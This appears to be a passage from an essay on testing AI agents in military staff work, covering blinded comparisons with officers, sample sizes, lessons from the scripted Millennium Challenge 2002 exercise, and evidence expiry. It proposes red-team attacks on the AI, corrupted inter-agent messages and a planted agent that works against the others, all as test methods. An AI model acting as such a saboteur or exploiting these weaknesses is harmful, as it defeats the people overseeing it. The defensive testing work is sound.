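1. A battalion commander writes an order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders and four AI agents receive it and make their plans.
2. Testers write unexpected reports. In some, the company can't carry out its mission but can still achieve the intent. In others, it has finished early, or a familiar sign has changed its meaning. A few reports look alarming but call for no change of plan.
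3. Before seeing any answers, the battalion commander writes down what a company should do and which other outcomes would be acceptable.
4. Officers and agents get the same reports, maps and time. They give a decision, their reasons and what they would tell the battalion.
5. A clerk puts the answers into one format and removes the names. The battalion commander judges whether each answer serves the intent, and guesses whether a person wrote it.
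6. Controllers play out the decisions in a simulation to see which would have worked.

Testers use the guesses to check whether the blinding worked. Language models write in a recognisable way, and a commander who can spot their answers may mark them up or down for that reason alone. The written reasons let testers tell a sound decision from a lucky one. The simulation is necessary because a commander's intent can be mistaken, and the commander would still give full marks to an agent that matched it perfectly.

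In Shattuck's exercise, 53% of the responses matched the commander's intent. Suppose that is also the true rate for officers today, and that agents would match 70% of the time. To detect the difference, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.53 × 0.47 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.53)² ≈ 125 independent episodes

Using 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a difference of this size if there is one. Shattuck had 32 episodes altogether, and even a trial with 32 in each group would miss a real difference of this size about seven times in ten. If agents matched only 60% of the time, each group would need about 780 episodes.

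Giving an agent the same report 125 times would measure its consistency on one problem, so testers need different reports. Two answers from the same officer are also related. If their correlation is 0.2, the officers' group needs about 150 answers, two from each of 75 people, which means roughly 19 battalions. Because officers and agents answer the same reports, testers can compare them report by report, which usually reduces the number of answers needed.

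Nineteen battalions is a lot for a research project, but an army could collect the episodes during ordinary training. Shattuck recommended the exercise to units as a cheap way to practise. The army could later add a group of captains who use the AI as a critic, or who get explanations from it before they plan. Each new group would need a similar number of episodes.

### How Millennium Challenge suppressed a surprise

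Even a well-designed test is of little use if its organisers can't accept the result. In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, which cost $250 million according to the National Security Archive (2024). The exercise, set in 2007, combined computer simulation with live troops. It tested new ideas for fighting quickly with better information, including using a database to analyse the enemy as a system.

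*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews with both sides to describe a simulated conflict in which Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the "Red" force against the American "Blue" force. Blue issued an ultimatum that Red could not accept, so Van Riper attacked first. He launched missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and used speedboats full of explosives. Within about ten minutes, Red had sunk 19 American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

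The organisers refloated the ships and began to restrict Red. Van Riper described the restrictions in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon declassified in 2024. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's forces. Controllers had Red switch on its radars so that Blue could bomb them. They also had Red surrender two islands that Blue wasn't strong enough to attack. When Blue couldn't find the Red commander, the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death.

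General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, defended the exercise in a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said he had transport aircraft for only 36 hours, so the live landings couldn't wait for Blue to fight its way in or for chemical agents to clear. The Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon, but the real ships had to stay in peacetime training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions. Controllers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defences because these kept firing at civilian traffic. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance.

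His explanation makes the sinking weak evidence of how a real fleet would have fared. In his report, Van Riper answers only part of it. A retired naval officer recalculated the losses without Red's air-launched missiles, which the simulation had made impossible for Blue to shoot down, and found that only one fewer ship would have been lost. The recalculation did not correct for the ships' position.

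However, Kernan's explanation does not make Blue's later victory a valid result. In its final report, which Zenko quotes, the command conceded that "the end state was scripted" and that the scripting ensured that Blue would win.

Refloating the ships was reasonable, since thousands of troops were waiting to train. But the organisers could have recorded the sinking as the result of one run, corrected the simulation and run it again with Red still free to choose its tactics. Kernan said he would prefer to test new ideas mostly in simulation, because organisers can stop, reset and repeat it.

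Blue's use of information is more relevant to AI than the number of ships it lost. Before the exercise, an intelligence summary had noted that Red seemed to be practising simultaneous strikes on a major American ship. According to Van Riper, Blue's database also recorded that Red sent sensitive messages by courier. Blue still attacked Red's communications, expecting Red to switch to phones that Blue could intercept. The organisers had a chance to study why Blue did not change its plan despite having good information.

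Blue's commander instead praised the analysis for making a special forces raid possible. Van Riper reported that the controllers had supplied the information for that raid, and that somebody later worked backwards to connect it to the database. A decision aid can look very good in an exercise if the organisers supply the information it is credited with providing.

Controllers sometimes have to overrule a simulation, for example when it produces an absurd result. Yanoschik, who worked on Army experiments at Fort Benning, argues that they should do so only under procedures they have explained beforehand, because otherwise participants lose confidence in the model. In a test of AI, the controllers should also log each intervention and publish the results with and without it.

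### Free opponents, corrupted advice and missing software

The opposing team in a test needs the freedom that Van Riper lost, and a good reason to win. It should have a copy of the AI and several weeks to look for weaknesses in simulation, as the researchers who beat the Go programs did. It should then exploit the most serious weakness it found against a headquarters that has had no warning. After the developers fix that weakness, the team should attack again with a new method. It will probably find a weakness every time, so the useful measurements are how long it takes to find one and how well the headquarters recovers.

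Testers can also introduce faults themselves. Richard and colleagues suggest altering a correct message as one agent passes it to another, then checking whether the error spreads or something stops it. They also suggest giving agents contradictory goals, withholding information from some of them, and planting an agent that works against the rest.

The same method works on people. If officers approve 98% of an AI's recommendations, testers can't tell from that rate alone whether the AI is excellent or the officers have stopped reading. To find out, testers could secretly insert 40 bad recommendations over several months of exercises. If the officers catch 30, their review is a real check, but if they catch three, it is a formality. The bad recommendations must be rare, because officers who expect them will be unusually alert. They should also be used only in training, where missing one can't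 get anybody killed.

Exercise controllers should sometimes switch the AI off without warning, halfway through an operation, to test whether the staff knows enough about the plan to take it over. A separate exercise, in which the staff plans from the start without AI, tests how much skill the staff has kept. If an army repeated that exercise every year and compared the results with those of earlier staffs, it could detect a gradual loss of skill before a war exposed it.

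### When test evidence expires

A test result applies to one version of the AI, one staff and one enemy, and all three change. Armed forces normally retest software after a declared update. But Richard and colleagues describe a shipboard agent that maintains a picture of the sea across successive watches. It passes its own guesses to the next watch along with the observations. As both accumulate, the agent behaves differently from the one that passed the test, even without a declared update.

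Testers can check whether an agent has changed since it passed its test by keeping a frozen copy from that time and regularly giving both versions the same sample of real inputs. If their responses differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the agent may need a new test. How large a difference should trigger one remains unsettled.

Comparing the agent with a frozen copy of itself can reveal changes in the agent but not changes in the war. If radio silence stops meaning withdrawal, both versions will still predict withdrawal and agree with each other, so somebody also has to compare their predictions with what happens.

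Richard and colleagues want evidence to have stated expiry conditions and a named owner. For the brigade's convoy agent, approval might lapse after 60 days, or sooner if any of the following happens:

- its developers change the model, its tools or a source of data;
- the enemy uses a weapon or method outside the mission envelope;
- three of its predictions in a row turn out wrong;
- most of the staff who trained with it leave.

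Sixty days may be too long to rely on some evidence. A test that assumed the Excalibur shell's early hit rate, for example, might have been worthless within six weeks. Minor changes need not require a full retest. Medical device regulators let manufacturers agree a range of updates in advance, and an army could likewise approve routine map corrections in advance. But adding another agent requires a new test of the whole group, even if the new agent has passed its own test.

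Part of the retesting can be quick. An agent could answer 125 reports overnight, and an officer who spent five minutes on each answer could judge them all in about ten and a half hours. The developers must never see the reports, and testers should replace some of them each time. Tests of the whole staff take much longer to arrange, so after a major update the agent should go back to only making recommendations until the staff has worked with the new version.

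In a war, a commander may have good reason to keep using an agent whose approval has lapsed, because the staff may be too small to manage without it. The owner of the evidence should then tell the commander which condition failed and which of the agent's decisions depend on that condition, so that a person can take over those decisions first.
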